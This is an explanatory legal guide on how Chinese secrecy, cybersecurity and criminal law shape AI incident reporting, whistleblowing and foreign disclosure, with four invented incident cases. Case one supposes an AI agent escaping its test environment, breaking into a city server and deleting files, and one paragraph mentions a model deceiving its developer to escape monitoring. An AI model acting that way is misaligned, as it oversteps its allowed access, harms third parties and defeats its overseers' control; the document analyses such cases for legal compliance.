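The article has no exception for secrecy. Article 18 of the same law has one, which a laboratory could easily misread as covering leaks. It applies only to the information an organisation normally gives people before handling their data, which the organisation may omit if a law or administrative regulation requires confidentiality.

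The secrecy law still limits what the notice can contain, and the cause is the hardest part to explain. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model exposes 300 patients' records because of a flaw in a classified system. The notice could probably tell patients that a technical fault let outsiders read their diagnoses and telephone numbers between 3 and 5 March, without describing the system. That wording reveals little about the cause but lets patients protect themselves. If the hospital's use of the system is also secret, the laboratory should ask the department that receives its incident report to approve the wording.

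Other people may be harmed even if no personal information leaks. Under Article 11 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, an organisation whose data incident harms the lawful interests of people or other organisations must promptly tell them about the incident, its consequences and the remedies, by telephone, text message, email or public notice. This duty might not apply to the laboratory's state secrets and work secrets, which the regulations leave to other rules.

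Even if the laboratory treats its internal review of the fault as a work secret, it would still have to warn users about security defects under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law. It can tell them how to avoid the danger without disclosing the review.

### Staff who need the facts

The engineers best able to fix a fault may not be allowed to read the accident file. Under Article 21 of the law, the head of the laboratory, or someone the head designates, can give them access, but must follow any rules the original classifying body has set on adding readers. A laboratory that classified the file itself could therefore bring in a specialist from another team the same afternoon. But if the file contains a ministry's secret and the ministry has reserved the right to approve readers, the ministry must approve the specialist first.

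The implementing regulations require the laboratory to keep a record of everyone who learns information at the top two levels. If foreign employees need a state secret for their work, the laboratory must also carry out an assessment, sign a secrecy agreement with them and make sure they follow it.

### Staff who want to report a hidden danger

A researcher may believe that managers are concealing a dangerous fault. Chinese law has several channels for reporting misconduct, but none of those below fully covers a classified AI failure.

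| Channel | What it covers | Protection for the person reporting | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy administration | Suspected breaches of the secrecy rules | Protection of lawful rights; confidentiality on request | Dangers that involve no breach of secrecy |
| Cybersecurity authorities | Acts that endanger cybersecurity | Confidentiality and protection of lawful rights | No clear route for classified details |
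| Work-safety authorities | Workplace hazards and violations | Employers may not cut pay or dismiss staff for reporting | Most failures that threaten nobody's physical safety at work |

The confidentiality in the first row comes from the 2018 measures on leak cases, which require officials to record an informant's wish to stay anonymous and to protect their identity. The implementing regulations also provide rewards for people who promptly report leaks. A researcher could therefore be rewarded for reporting that a colleague had leaked the accident file, but the secrecy rules offer no reward for reporting the danger the file describes.

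The researcher might be able to report some hidden dangers indirectly through the secrecy channel. If managers classified a warning that people living near a power plant were entitled to receive, the researcher could report the classification as a suspected breach of the ban on classifying matters that must be public. This is an inference, and such a report would not help if the classification were valid.

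Article 21 has no exception for a researcher who shows a classified file to a regulator without approval, and the person who must approve this may be the one hiding the danger. The researcher would be safer leaving classified details out of the first message, stating only that there is a serious safety problem, and asking the regulator to arrange a secure meeting. If the project's existence is secret, the message should not name it.

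AI ethics committees may be another place to raise a concern. A Chinese draft translated by CSET, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires technology companies, universities and others that build AI to set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. The committee must confirm that their technology does not endanger human life or undermine the Party-led social order. China released a final trial version in April 2026. A committee could ask managers to stop a dangerous project, but it has little independence because the developer sets it up or pays it.

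Foreign rules on advanced AI deal with this problem more directly. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) includes whistleblower protections among the provisions that govern leading developers in California and the EU. Those protections would not shield an employee in China from prosecution under Chinese secrecy law.

### Foreign partners and evaluators

Article 37 covers organs and units that give state secrets to a body outside China, or to an office that a foreign body has set up inside China. A foreign university's branch in Shanghai is therefore a foreign recipient. The 2010 law required approval from a State Council department or its provincial counterpart. The current article refers only to "relevant state provisions", so the laboratory has to check those provisions to see who must approve.

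Under Article 44 of the implementing regulations, the laboratory must review and assess the transfer, sign a secrecy agreement and make sure the recipient meets the secrecy requirements. Neither article sets a deadline for the procedure or an exception for emergencies. If a foreign partner is running a copy of a model with a dangerous flaw, the laboratory may need to send an unclassified instruction to switch it off and explain the reason later.

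Article 28 sets stricter rules for documents and storage devices that contain state secrets. No one may post or ship them abroad, and people need official approval to carry or transmit them across the border. Top-secret items may not leave the country unless the state provides otherwise. Reading a secret aloud on a video call with a foreign body would still provide the secret to that body, even though the rules on documents would not apply.

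A foreign evaluator that tests models for dangerous abilities will often want the incident log. Article 37 doesn't apply if the log contains no state secrets. Even then, the 2021 vulnerability rules bar sending information about unpublished flaws to foreign bodies other than the product's provider, so the laboratory may have to remove technical details that the evaluator needs. The evaluator could instead test for a general type of failure without learning how to exploit the particular flaw.

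The 2023 Anti-Espionage Law covers more than state secrets. Under its definition, spying includes cases where someone in China colludes with a foreign body, even one that isn't a spy agency, to illegally provide it with documents or data that bear on national security and interests. An ordinary research exchange shouldn't meet this definition, but a foreign group that paid an engineer for internal logs on the power grid would clearly be at risk. CBL Translations advises foreign companies to have their Chinese subsidiaries check documents for national security problems before sending them to the parent company.

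### Foreign governments

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The article applies to all data, whether or not it has been classified. Fines for a breach start at 100,000 yuan and can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information.

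It is unclear whether a safety regulator counts as a law-enforcement body. The European Commission's AI Office looks like one because it supervises developers and can help the Commission impose fines. The California emergency office that receives incident reports looks less like one, though the state's attorney general can sue over a failure to report. A developer that sends data without being asked also takes a risk. A lawyer could argue that Article 36 covers only answers to a foreign request, because its first sentence deals with requests, but the sentence containing the ban doesn't mention them.

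The ban applies only to data stored in China. If a Chinese company's chatbot injures users in France and the logs are on a server in Ireland, the company can use those logs without approval under Article 36. If explaining the injuries required training records stored in Beijing, the company would need approval to use them. If those records contained state secrets, Article 37 of the secrecy law would apply as well.

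### When foreign law also requires a report

A Chinese developer that offers its models abroad may owe incident reports under foreign laws. The main ones are as follows.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, for serious incidents in the EU | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
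| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act covers anyone who provides models or systems on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, so developers should check whether that date still applies.

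SB 53 covers fewer developers. Kodama and Chen put its threshold at 10^26 operations and note that a developer can reach it by starting to train such a model. A Chinese company whose models all fall below the threshold doesn't have to report to California under SB 53, even if it has many users there. The law doesn't exclude foreign companies, though California would struggle to enforce a penalty against one with no assets in the United States. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027.

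The break-in at the Chinese power company would not require a report under Article 73, which covers incidents in the EU. It is less certain whether Article 55 would require one, because that article doesn't limit where the incident happens. If the same model is on sale in Europe, the AI Office might expect to hear about a failure in China that European users could also experience.

A developer could even have to report an incident to a foreign government when the published Chinese rules don't require a report. California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. No one has to be harmed. If the model does this on a server in Beijing, the developer may have 15 days to report it to California, even though it has no clear duty to report it in China.

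These foreign laws have no general exception for Chinese secrecy law. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect US national security or to comply with US federal or state law, but it doesn't mention foreign law. The Chinese approval procedures have no published time limits, so a developer with 72 hours to report could miss the deadline while waiting for an answer.

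For many incidents, the developer can reduce the conflict by preparing a short foreign report from unclassified facts and data stored abroad. For example, it could report that the model gave dangerous medical advice to 40 users in Spain, and that the company has withdrawn the model, without revealing a Chinese secret. If the foreign regulator needs to know the cause and the cause is classified, the developer should ask for Chinese approval at once and, if it lawfully can, tell the regulator that the report is incomplete. If approval never comes, the developer will probably break the foreign law, because its staff in China could go to prison for breaking Chinese law.

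### The crimes

Under Article 398 of the Criminal Law, it is a crime to leak state secrets, deliberately or through negligence, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison, or seven if the circumstances are especially serious. The article is aimed at state officials, but courts can also apply it to other people.

Article 111 punishes stealing, spying out, buying or illegally supplying state secrets or "intelligence" for a foreign body or person. A Supreme People's Court interpretation of the article, which took effect in January 2001, links the punishment to the level and number of secrets. No later replacement is known. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* reproduces the interpretation in Chinese with a partial translation.

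| What someone illegally supplies abroad | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Material at the lowest level, or intelligence, in a less serious case | Up to 5 years |
| Highly secret material, or at least three items at the lowest level | 5 to 10 years |
| Top-secret material, or at least three highly secret items | 10 years to life |

Serious harm to national security can also move a case into a higher row, regardless of how many items are involved. The courts can impose the death penalty if the harm is especially grave and the circumstances are especially vile.

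How someone discloses a state secret can determine which crime they commit. Under Article 6 of the interpretation, sending a state secret to a foreign recipient over the internet falls under Article 111, while publishing it online falls under Article 398 if the circumstances are serious. An engineer who emails a classified accident report to a journalist in London therefore risks a much longer sentence than one who posts it on a Chinese forum. Uploading it to a foreign website that anyone can read could fall under either article.

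Article 111 is much broader than the classification system because it also covers "intelligence". The interpretation defines this as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are either not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules. Information can meet that definition without a classification officer, a catalogue entry or a mark. An unpublished list of flaws in the power company's network would probably qualify, and so might many work secrets. A report that a consumer chatbot gives wrong train times should not qualify, because it has no real bearing on national security.

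### Unmarked documents and later appraisal

Under Article 5 of the interpretation, the lack of a secrecy mark on a document is not in itself a defence. Someone who sends unmarked information abroad can be guilty of illegally supplying state secrets if they know, or *should* know, that it bears on national security and interests.

Investigators can obtain an official appraisal of information after it has been shared, but an engineer deciding whether to share a log has no equivalent right to one in advance. The 2001 interpretation provided for appraisals of state secrets only, but Article 63 of the implementing regulations now covers intelligence as well. An appraiser can look for a catalogue entry for a state secret, but has much less guidance on intelligence, which by definition lies outside the classification system.

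In May 2003 Zheng Enchong, a Shanghai lawyer, faxed an article about forced demolitions to Human Rights in China, a group in New York. The article came from an internal publication of Xinhua, the state news agency, and had no secrecy mark. Shanghai's secrecy office identified it as a state secret only after the police had confiscated a copy.

That October a court sentenced Zheng to three years in prison for illegally providing state secrets abroad. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Authorities Punish Imprisoned Activist Zheng Enchong After He Receives Human Rights Award* (2006) translates the appeal court's reasoning. The judges accepted that the article had no classification mark but held that Zheng "should have known" it was secret because it came from an internal publication and concerned social stability. By that reasoning, an AI laboratory's internal bulletin about a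 model that caused public alarm could be dangerous to send abroad.

Zheng's work may explain why the authorities prosecuted him. He had advised more than 500 families displaced by redevelopment in Shanghai, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China argues that the city wanted to keep control of a corruption scandal in its property market. The commission also found that Party websites carried other articles from the same internal publication. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese secrecy laws often snare the unsuspecting* reports activists' view that such prosecutions use a technicality to punish people who challenge the state. An AI researcher who shared one internal notice with a foreign colleague might therefore attract less attention than Zheng did, but the same rule would apply.

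The second case involved Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China who worked for the US consultancy IHS Energy. In 2005, according to the court, he helped the firm buy a commercial database with the locations and reserves of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites, most of them belonging to the state-controlled company PetroChina. State security officers detained him in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and fined him 200,000 yuan.

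Officials classified the database only after the sale, according to the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group cited in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010). The same account reports that the court gave few details of the harm to national security, and that Chinese criminal courts cannot question an agency's classification. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the court said in its verdict that Xue had "endangered our country's national security", and that the sentence was close to the ten-year limit recommended for all but extremely serious violations.

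Xue's case is more relevant to an AI developer, because a database of oil wells resembles a technical dataset that a company might buy, combine with others and send to its foreign office. But the case predates the 2010 law and the current rules, which require officials to classify information when the secret arises. A defendant today could argue that officials may not classify data as secret after the sale. The prosecution could answer that the appraisal only confirmed that the data were already secret, or that they were at least intelligence.

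### What recent prosecutions suggest

Most cases that officials now publicise involve clearer wrongdoing. In November 2026 an account overseen by the secrecy administration reported a death sentence for a central official surnamed Ma, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country* (2026). A foreign spy agency had recruited him. CBS News' *Chinese official sentenced to death for spying and leaking "top secret" information* (2026) adds that he received monthly payments for intelligence.

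A case notice on Soochow University's website describes an aerospace engineer surnamed Zhu, who photographed classified files for a foreign spy agency. He earned 596,400 yuan and received 15 years in prison.

A technician's case is closer to an ordinary workplace mistake. In August 2026 the authorities publicised the prosecution of a man surnamed Huang, who had kept scans of classified maps on his own hard drive after leaving a water resources institute. Global Times' *Former water resources technician prosecuted for retaining classified topographic maps* (2026) reports that he faced criminal liability eight years after he left. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and knew his duties, so he had not just misunderstood an unmarked page. An AI engineer who keeps a classified accident log at home as proof of a cover-up could face a similar charge even without showing it to anyone.

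These cases can't show how often officials prosecute people for sharing unmarked or internal documents. The Associated Press' *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) notes that Chinese courts typically don't publish information about state security cases, and the secrecy administration has reason to publicise the cases that make the best warnings. WilmerHale argues that uncertainty over what is secret puts anyone who publishes or transfers information at risk. This overstates the danger for material that plainly has nothing to do with national security, but it is a fair warning about an internal account of how a model broke into a power company, even if no page is marked.

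### Official publication

The authorities can remove much of this risk by publishing the facts, because formal publication under Article 20 declassifies them without a separate decision.

The body that releases information must have the power to do so. A laboratory could not use Article 20 to publish a ministry's network plan just because the plan appears in the laboratory's accident report. It can instead suggest declassification to the body that classified the plan, or to that body's superior, under Article 22 of the implementing regulations. A laboratory under a ministry should also ask the ministry before publishing facts that the two handled together.

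The law doesn't define "formal publication". A notice on the ministry's website or a statement at its press conference should qualify, but an official's private remark to a reporter or an anonymous leak should not, however widely the leak spreads.

Only the published facts lose their secrecy. Suppose the ministry in charge of the inquiry announces that an AI model being tested entered the power company's systems through an unprotected account, and tells other companies to close such accounts. Engineers could then repeat the announcement to foreign colleagues, and the developer could include it in a foreign incident report. Platforms would have no secrecy grounds for removing posts that quote it. An engineer who added the model's name or explained its classified training method could still be committing a crime.

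Article 20 leaves the timing to the body that holds the secret. A laboratory facing a foreign deadline or a worried public can draft a short statement and send it to the ministry with a request to publish, preferably on the day of the accident.

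## Apply the rules to four invented incidents

The four incidents below, including their laboratories, times and figures, are invented. The same questions apply to each, in the same order: what the laboratory's status is, whether the facts are a state secret, whether they are a work secret, which reports the laboratory must file, and what it may tell outsiders. In a real incident, staff would have to answer some of these questions before they knew what had happened.

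### Case one: an agent takes down a city's website

A research institute directly under a ministry is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. At 9.00 a.m. on a Tuesday the agent leaves its test environment through a network connection that an engineer forgot to close. It gets into a city government's server and deletes configuration files, and the city's website goes down. The institute's engineers notice at 9.20 and disconnect the agent. The city restores the site at 12.30 p.m.

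The institute has a secrecy office and two classified satellite projects, so it is an organ or unit. Its ministry has delegated classification authority to it, but only for satellite imagery.

Most of the facts are not state secrets. The agent project is unclassified and uses nothing from the satellite work, which rules out derivative classification. The delegated authority also doesn't cover agents. The institute could propose secrecy for an unlisted matter, but it would need to show how a leak would harm national security. Anyone who tried to open the city's website that morning already knows about the outage. The best candidate for secrecy is the flaw that let the agent into the server, if other government websites share it.

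The flaw could also be a work secret until those websites fix it. The engineer's mistake might qualify too if "some adverse effect" includes embarrassment. Neither label would excuse the institute from reporting.

The length of the outage makes the incident reportable. In Yang's summary of the official grading guide, an incident is "relatively major", the lowest grade that operators must report, if a city government website is down for two hours, and "major" if it is down for six. An institute directly under a central organ has two hours to report to that organ's cyberspace office, according to the cyberspace regulator's question-and-answer text.

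These two periods overlap. The outage reaches two hours at 11.00, but under CBL Translations' version of the measures, operators grade an incident when they become aware of it. A cautious institute would therefore count from 9.20 and report by 11.20, only 20 minutes after the incident becomes reportable. On a more generous reading, it would count from 11.00 and have until 1.00 p.m. The institute has little reason to rely on the later deadline, because it can send a short first report and add the cause afterwards.

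| Clock | Time since discovery | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 9.20 a.m. | 0 | Engineers discover the escape and disconnect the agent |
| 10.20 a.m. | 1 hour | Deadline if the incident involves critical infrastructure |
| 11.00 a.m. | 1 hour 40 minutes | The outage reaches two hours and becomes reportable |
| 11.20 a.m. | 2 hours | The institute's deadline, on the cautious reading |
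| 1.20 p.m. | 4 hours | The city's own deadline, if it also noticed at 9.20 |
| 9.20 a.m. on Wednesday | 24 hours | Safest limit for missing details; deadline for a leak report if a state secret may have got out |
| 30 days after the response ends | About a month | Final report |

The one-hour deadline would apply if, for example, the agent had also stopped a water company's control system for 15 minutes and the authorities had designated that system as critical infrastructure. The report would go to the department that oversees the system's protection and to the police. If the system stayed down for more than an hour, the department would have half an hour to alert the national authorities.

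Without the water company, the institute's report could lawfully stop at the ministry, because the ministry's cyberspace office has to inform the national administration only if an incident is major or worse. If the website were still down at 3.00 p.m., the incident would become major and the office would have an hour to pass the report on. Officials who failed to do so could face sanctions under Article 10 of the measures. The city reports to the provincial cyberspace administration, so the authorities get a second account in any case.

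The institute probably has to report damage to someone else's network. It should also consider a police report, since the agent broke into the server.

Recent guidance on agents does not change these deadlines. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists preventing loss of control among its principles and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The framework is a standards committee's guidance, not a law, but officials considering leniency could compare the institute's precautions with it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on agents among 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and a research academy under the industry ministry. The eight measures it lists include better security defences and internal oversight, but none covers reporting incidents.

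After a secrecy review, the institute could publicly confirm when the outage began, that a program under test caused it, and that engineers have disconnected the program. It should leave out the unfixed flaw and not send details of it to foreign colleagues.

The result depends on the length of the outage. If the city had restored its website at 10.45 a.m., the incident would have stayed below the two-hour threshold. The institute would then probably have had no duty to report it under the measures, unless it crossed another threshold, such as a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan.

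### Case two: a chatbot leaks two million people's records

A city investment fund owns 40 per cent of a company that runs a public chatbot. A software error lets outsiders download the names, telephone numbers and chat histories of two million users. The company's security staff discover this at 2.00 p.m. on a Saturday, when copies are already circulating on an online forum.

The company has no classified contracts, so it is probably not an organ or unit. The city's stake makes no difference, because the test is involvement with state secrets.

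Treating the leak as a state secret would be hard to justify. The company has no authority to classify anything. These records are also both private personal matters and information whose spread nobody can control, and the 2025 classification provisions bar the classification of either.

The best argument for secrecy would be the size of the data set, since two million chat histories together might reveal, for instance, which users work at military bases. But the central body in charge of the field would have to agree, and even then secrecy would protect only the contents of the records. Announcing the leak and warning users about fraudulent calls would reveal none of those contents.

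Some chats could contain state secrets if officials had pasted classified documents into the chatbot. Article 41 of the implementing regulations forbids staff of organs and units to process state secrets on unclassified systems in breach of the rules, but a few of the two million users may have done so anyway. If the company found such a document among the leaked chats, it would have to report that leak to the secrecy administration, the police or the state security authorities. Read literally, the exception for incidents involving state secrets might then exempt the whole leak from ordinary reporting over a single document. That would be odd, and the company would be safer sending the ordinary report without the document's contents.

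The facts are probably not a work secret either, because Article 64 binds organs and units. The cyberspace administration might protect its own copy of the company's report as a work secret, but that wouldn't stop the company from talking about the leak.

The reporting duty is much clearer. Two million people is above the one-million threshold for a relatively major incident and below the ten-million threshold for a major one. The company must report to the provincial cyberspace administration by 6.00 p.m. that Saturday, because the measures make no exception for weekends. The provincial administration doesn't have to pass the report to the national one within an hour, because that rule applies only to incidents graded major or higher.

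A smaller leak can also be reportable under the measures because of the kind of data involved. Mayer Brown writes that any leak of "important data" makes an incident at least relatively major, and that a leak of "core data", a more sensitive category, makes it at least major. In Yang's translation of the grading guide, the leak must also threaten national security and social stability. The difference could matter to a company that had lost a small but sensitive data set.

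The company may have to file other reports too. The industry ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents could apply if the company falls within the ministry's field. If the chatbot acts as a companion, the company should also check the measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Lawyers at Han Kun say these measures deal specifically with AI that interacts emotionally with users over time.

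The company has to tell its users about the leak. It can't rely on the exception for remedies that effectively prevent harm, because strangers already have copies of the records. It can speak to journalists without a secrecy review, since only organs and units must carry one out.

The result would be the opposite if the two million records had come from a ministry's classified personnel database that the company was using to train a model. The records would then already have been state secrets. The company would probably be a unit that must report the leak within 24 hours, and its cybersecurity report would follow the separate rules for state secrets.

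### Case three: a military model fails in trials

A private company with a secrecy qualification for weapons research builds a target-recognition model for a drone under a contract with an air force research body. The contract documents classify the distance at which the model can recognise a target as highly secret. During a trial on a closed range, the model misidentifies a parked radar truck as its target and the drone crashes beside it. Nobody is hurt, but the recovery team can't find one of the drone's memory cards.

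The company is probably an organ or unit because it holds state secrets. Under Article 63 of the law, as shown in NPC Observer's comparison chart, the Central Military Commission writes the detailed secrecy rules for the armed forces, and those rules govern the air force body. The company is not part of the armed forces, so the ordinary secrecy law should still apply to it, although the contract may add military requirements.

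Much of the trial report will be a state secret through derivative classification. If the report gives the distance at which the model misidentified the truck as its target, it reveals new detail about the classified recognition range. That part has the same highly secret level, secrecy term and permitted readers as the contract documents, and the company can mark it without classification authority. If the company is unsure whether the air force body has changed the original classification, it can ask, and the classification provisions require a prompt answer.

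Derivative classification does not cover everything that went wrong. A torn cable on the launch vehicle, for example, reveals nothing about the model's performance. The case would be harder if the drone had also ignored an order to turn back, because that defect may be unrelated to anything in the contract documents. If so, someone would have to classify it as a new secret, probably under a military catalogue that the company may not have seen. The company should protect the information and ask the air force body to decide.

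The secrecy rules can also apply to the drone itself. The implementing regulations have a separate category for equipment that is a state secret (*mipin*). The rules for this category cover testing as well as production, and they extend to any parts that involve state secrets. If the drone falls into this category, the company has to guard the wreckage as well as the report.

The remaining facts, such as a delay to the trial schedule, could be work secrets if a leak would have some adverse effect. The company would have little need for the label, since its contract probably already forbids it to discuss the trials.

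The crash may not require a cybersecurity report. If only the drone was damaged, the company could argue that no network or information system was harmed. A regulator might answer that the drone's onboard computer is an information system, and a loss of more than 5 million yuan would cross the threshold. Even then, the report would not go through the ordinary system, because incidents involving state secrets follow other rules. The air force body is the most likely recipient, but the published measures do not confirm this or set a deadline.

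The deadline for reporting the missing memory card is clearer. If the card holds state secrets, the company probably has 24 hours to report a possible leak to the secrecy administration and, since it has no parent department, should also tell the air force body. The 2018 measures on leak cases treat a missing highly secret item as leaked if nobody finds it within 60 days, or within 10 days for a top-secret item, but the company can't wait that long to report.

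The company can say almost nothing in public, particularly if the contract itself is secret. If wreckage had fallen into fishing waters, the local government could warn boats to keep away without mentioning the model.

The problem would be harder if the company also sold a rescue drone that used the same recognition software. Customers would need to know about the fault, but a warning based on the trial report could reveal a state secret. The company could test the rescue drone separately, using only civilian data. If the fault appeared again, the company could probably use those results to report a product defect and warn customers. This is an inference from the limits on derivative classification, and the company would be wise to show the air force body the wording first.

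The result would be reversed if the failed system contained nothing from the classified contract. If the company had instead crashed its ordinary rescue drone during a civilian trial, there would be no existing secret to carry over. The company would send any cybersecurity report to the provincial cyberspace administration, within four hours if the damage was serious enough.

### Case four: a safety test finds a dangerous capability

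An AI institute founded by a city government tests a general-purpose language model before release. On a Monday morning, testers find that the model can give workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Nobody makes the substance, and the model and the test records stay on the institute's servers.

The institute has one classified contract, for an unrelated project, so it probably counts as an "organ or unit". It has no classification authority. If it were not an organ or unit, it could not use the work-secret rules or the procedure for unlisted matters.

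Whether the finding is a state secret depends on which part of it someone wants to protect. The instructions and the prompts that produced them could help an attacker, so the case for classifying them is fairly strong. The sentence "our model failed a chemical weapons test" reveals much less. If anyone could get the same instructions from a free, downloadable model, the institute would struggle to argue that it could still control who knows them.

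No published catalogue entry clearly covers such a finding. The institute can propose a secrecy level and protect the test report provisionally while the secrecy administration decides. The process takes up to 20 working days if everyone meets the deadlines.

The institute could more easily treat the report as a work secret. It would need no outside decision and would face no time limit under the published rules. The risk that a criminal might use the instructions is plainly an adverse effect. A director who wanted as few people as possible to know would probably choose this option, because provisional classification would bring the finding to a government office within ten working days. The authorities could therefore know less about the finding if the institute chose the weaker label.

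The institute may have no duty to report the finding to anyone, because the test did no damage and the institute has not released the model.

The AI ethics review measures, in force since 2 April 2026, could be an exception. In an official explanation printed in the industry newspaper 中国电子报, three kinds of research need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
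- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry safety or health risks.

A general-purpose model intended for the public might fall into the second group. If the ethical risks of a listed project change significantly, the developer must repeat its own review and apply for another expert review. Discovering that a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon looks like a significant change. This institute would apply to the local authorities, while an institute directly under a ministry, like the one in case one, would apply to the competent central department. The experts have 30 days to respond.

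Even if this duty applies, it is a slow way to alert anyone, because the institute's ethics committee or an outside service centre must finish its review before the experts begin theirs. An application for a second review also has a different purpose from an incident report, since the experts check whether the first review was sound.

The timeline assumes that the institute proposes classification on the Monday of the discovery and that no public holidays fall in the next four weeks.

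| Time since discovery | What the institute must or may do |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | It may start treating the report as a work secret |
| Hours 1, 2 and 4 | The cybersecurity deadlines pass without a duty to report |
| Day 0 | It proposes a secrecy level and provisional protection begins |
| Day 14 (10 working days) | Last day to refer the proposal to the secrecy administration |
| Day 28 (20 working days) | Last day for a decision, if the referral came on day 14 |
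| Up to 6 months after the last ethics review | Usual limit for the next follow-up review, if the project is on the expert-review list |

A week-long public holiday could extend the four weeks to about five. If the secrecy administration decides the report is not a state secret, the institute can still treat it as a work secret.

While provisional protection lasts, the institute can't publish the protected details or send them to a foreign evaluator. It can voluntarily report them to a Chinese regulator through a secure channel. If it chooses the work-secret label instead, it has more freedom to warn other developers in general terms. After a secrecy review, it could also announce that it has delayed the model's release because of a safety test, leaving out the prompts and instructions.

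The result would be reversed if the institute had already released the model to the public in China, for example as a chatbot. The interim measures on generative AI would then require the institute to report the illegal output to the department in charge. It could still protect the instructions, but it could no longer keep the finding from the authorities.

### Results

In the table, "clear" means the answer follows from the published text and the invented facts. "Probable" means it also depends on an inference, and "unknown" means no published rule settles it.

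| Question | One: escaped agent | Two: leaked records | Three: military trial | Four: dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the laboratory an organ or unit? | Yes (clear) | No (probable) | Yes (probable) | Yes (probable) |
| Are the facts a state secret? | No for the outage (clear); perhaps for the flaw (unknown) | No for users' private records (clear) | Yes for content carried over from the contract documents (clear) | Perhaps for the instructions (unknown) |
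| Are they a work secret? | Yes for the unfixed flaw (probable) | No (probable) | Perhaps for the remaining facts (probable) | Yes for the instructions, if not a state secret (probable) |
| What must the laboratory report? | The incident within 2 hours, or 1 hour if it involves critical infrastructure (probable) | The leak within 4 hours (clear) | The missing card within 24 hours (probable); recipient and deadline for the failure itself (unknown) | No incident report (probable); a new expert ethics review (unknown) |
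| What may it say outside? | Basic facts after a secrecy review (clear) | It must notify users (clear) | Almost nothing about the trial (probable) | A general statement after a secrecy review (probable) |
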